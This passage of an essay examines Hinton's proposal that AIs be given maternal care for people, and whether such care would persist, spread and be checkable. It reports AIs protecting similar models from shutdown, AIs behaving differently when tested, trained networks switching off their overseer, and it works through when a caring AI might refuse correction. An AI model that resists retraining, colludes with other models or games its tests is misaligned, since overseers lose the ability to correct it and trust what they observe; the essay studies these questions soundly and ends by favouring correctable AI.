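The assumption of independence may be too pessimistic. If there is a 99% chance that a training method works every time and a 1% chance that it never works, care still has a 99% chance of lasting 100 generations. A caring AI would also want its successor to care and might be better than people at ensuring that it does. But each generation may be more complicated and harder to check than the last, so the risk could rise.

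Traits can also pass between AIs unnoticed. Balogh cites experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which one language model picked up another's traits by training on its output, even when that output was only strings of numbers. This happened when the two models had the same starting point or already behaved alike. An AI might pass on a hidden fault this way as easily as its care.

Not every change in an AI's values would be a loss. A presidential column from the Association for Psychological Science compares aligning AI with raising children, who have to adapt their parents' values to new conditions. A later AI might conclude that its predecessor had been too protective, and people might be grateful for the change. Inspectors would have to tell whether an AI had revised its view of what helps people or had stopped caring whether they were helped.

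### Competition between AIs

Care could also disappear without any AI changing its goals, if uncaring AIs became more common. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argued that AIs will evolve much as living things do, because they vary, pass on their traits and differ in how widely they spread. He expects that companies and armies, under pressure to win, will use the AIs that get results, and that many of these will be selfish or deceptive.

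Suppose 99% of AIs care about people and 1% don't, but users copy the uncaring ones 10% more often in each generation. After 49 generations, the uncaring AIs would be the majority. This would happen even if every caring AI preserved its goals perfectly.

Care can greatly reduce what an AI earns for itself. When Balogh set the task's reward at 60, his protected networks earned an average of 22.73 for themselves, compared with 68.67 for a network without a veto. He chose those rewards to put pressure on care, so the gap doesn't show what care would cost a real business. But it shows why someone who looked only at output might prefer the network without a veto, even though it let people go thirsty.

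Natural selection favoured caring mothers because their children shared their genes. AIs don't share genes with people, but people do much of the selecting among AIs. Dogs became friendlier because people kept the friendly ones, and a hospital has good reasons to buy an AI that cares whether its patients live. Governments could also ban AIs that failed tests of care. These pressures would favour caring AIs as long as buyers could recognise care and governments could enforce the ban. They would weaken if AIs took over the buying, or if an army feared that its enemy had already stopped requiring its AIs to care.

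Hendrycks has since proposed a substitute for kinship. In *Eigenism* he argues that an AI should give each being's wellbeing, *w*, a weight, *c*, based on how much of the AI's identity that being carries. A person who had shared years of private conversations and projects with an AI would carry part of what made it distinctive. The AI would add up *c × w* over everyone. Suppose a plan would raise the AI's wellbeing by 3 but lower that person's by 50. At a *c* of 0.1, the person's loss would count as 5, and the AI would reject the plan. At a *c* of 0.01, the loss would count as only 0.5, and the AI would go ahead.

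This may give some AIs a reason to protect the people they know, but someone whom no AI knew well would count for almost nothing. One version of the formula also divides the credit for a memory among everyone who holds it. Unlike a mother, an AI would then have less reason to protect a companion after sharing its memories of her with other AIs.

### Whether caring AIs would restrain the others

Hinton's suggestion that other AI "mothers" would restrain a rogue one is more promising if those AIs really care about people, because AIs that restrained one another only for their own safety could leave people unprotected. Hendrycks expects something similar, because an attack on people would also harm the AIs closest to those people.

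The caring AIs would need to be stronger together than the rogue AI and to notice it in time. Their numbers might not be enough, because destroying is often easier than protecting. Egan reports that Hinton made this point about cyberattacks in August 2026, saying that an attacker has to succeed only once but a defender has to succeed every time. A rogue AI that released a dangerous virus could kill millions of people even if the others shut it down the same day.

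The other AIs might also share the rogue's fault if they were copies of the same model. Models from different companies would be less likely to fail together, but they might still side with one another against people. Hendrycks cites research in which AIs acted to protect similar models from being shut down.

Policing would not help if the AI mothers all made the same mistake. If they all concluded that people were happiest under sedation, none of them would be a rogue, and they might restrain an AI that tried to wake people up.

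### Checking care while people still can

Hendrycks shares Hinton's doubts about control and writes that it produces only "obedience under pressure", which lasts only as long as the pressure. But people need some control now to instil care, because they have to train an AI, look for faults and train it again. An AI that can refuse may not let them.

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 show that this control is already imperfect, but not that care would work better.

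Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of care, because an AI may notice it is being tested. According to IBTimes UK, Hinton has mentioned research suggesting that some AIs change their behaviour when they notice. One of Balogh's trials gives another reason to look beyond behaviour. After the mother had left, he mixed in a source that labelled every action "fine". When this source made up 40% or more of the training signal for the child's scores, the veto became unreliable within 27 updates. But wrong choices did not reach one in a thousand until at least 129 updates after that, because the child had not yet discovered which wrong actions the veto no longer blocked. Inspectors who examined the scores would have found the fault long before those who watched only for harm.

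Hinton has suggested that countries could share this kind of work. He told Zhao that making an AI not want control is more or less separate from making it cleverer. Research institutes could therefore test methods on their own countries' best AIs and exchange the results without revealing how those AIs work.

However, care does not automatically make an AI accept correction. Balogh gave some child networks a switch that turned off the mother while she was still training them. He calculated that a child would use the switch if the reward for helping was less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. The rules against harming thirsty people did not prevent this, because they did not protect the mother.

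An AI with real care might resist retraining because it thought the change would make it worse for people, much as a mother will try to stop a doctor she thinks is about to harm her child. This resistance benefits people if the AI is right, but makes the mistake permanent if its care is misdirected. People may be unable to tell which case they are in.

A caring AI that doubted its own judgement would have reason to accept correction. Suppose that letting people correct it would do them 1 unit of harm if its care was already right, through delay or a mistaken change, and prevent 50 units of harm if its care was wrong. If the AI saw a 10% chance that its care was wrong, the expected benefit of correction would be 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1 = 4.1 units, so it should accept for people's sake. But it should refuse if it thought the chance was below about 2%, and a superintelligence might be very sure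 of itself. Developers would therefore want an AI that accepted correction even when it was confident, at least until they had good evidence that its confidence was justified.

Such an AI would sometimes let people make mistakes that it could have prevented. This is a real drawback, but people can usually recover from wrongly correcting an AI if they can still correct it again. If they give it powers they cannot take back before they know what it cares about, the harm may be permanent.
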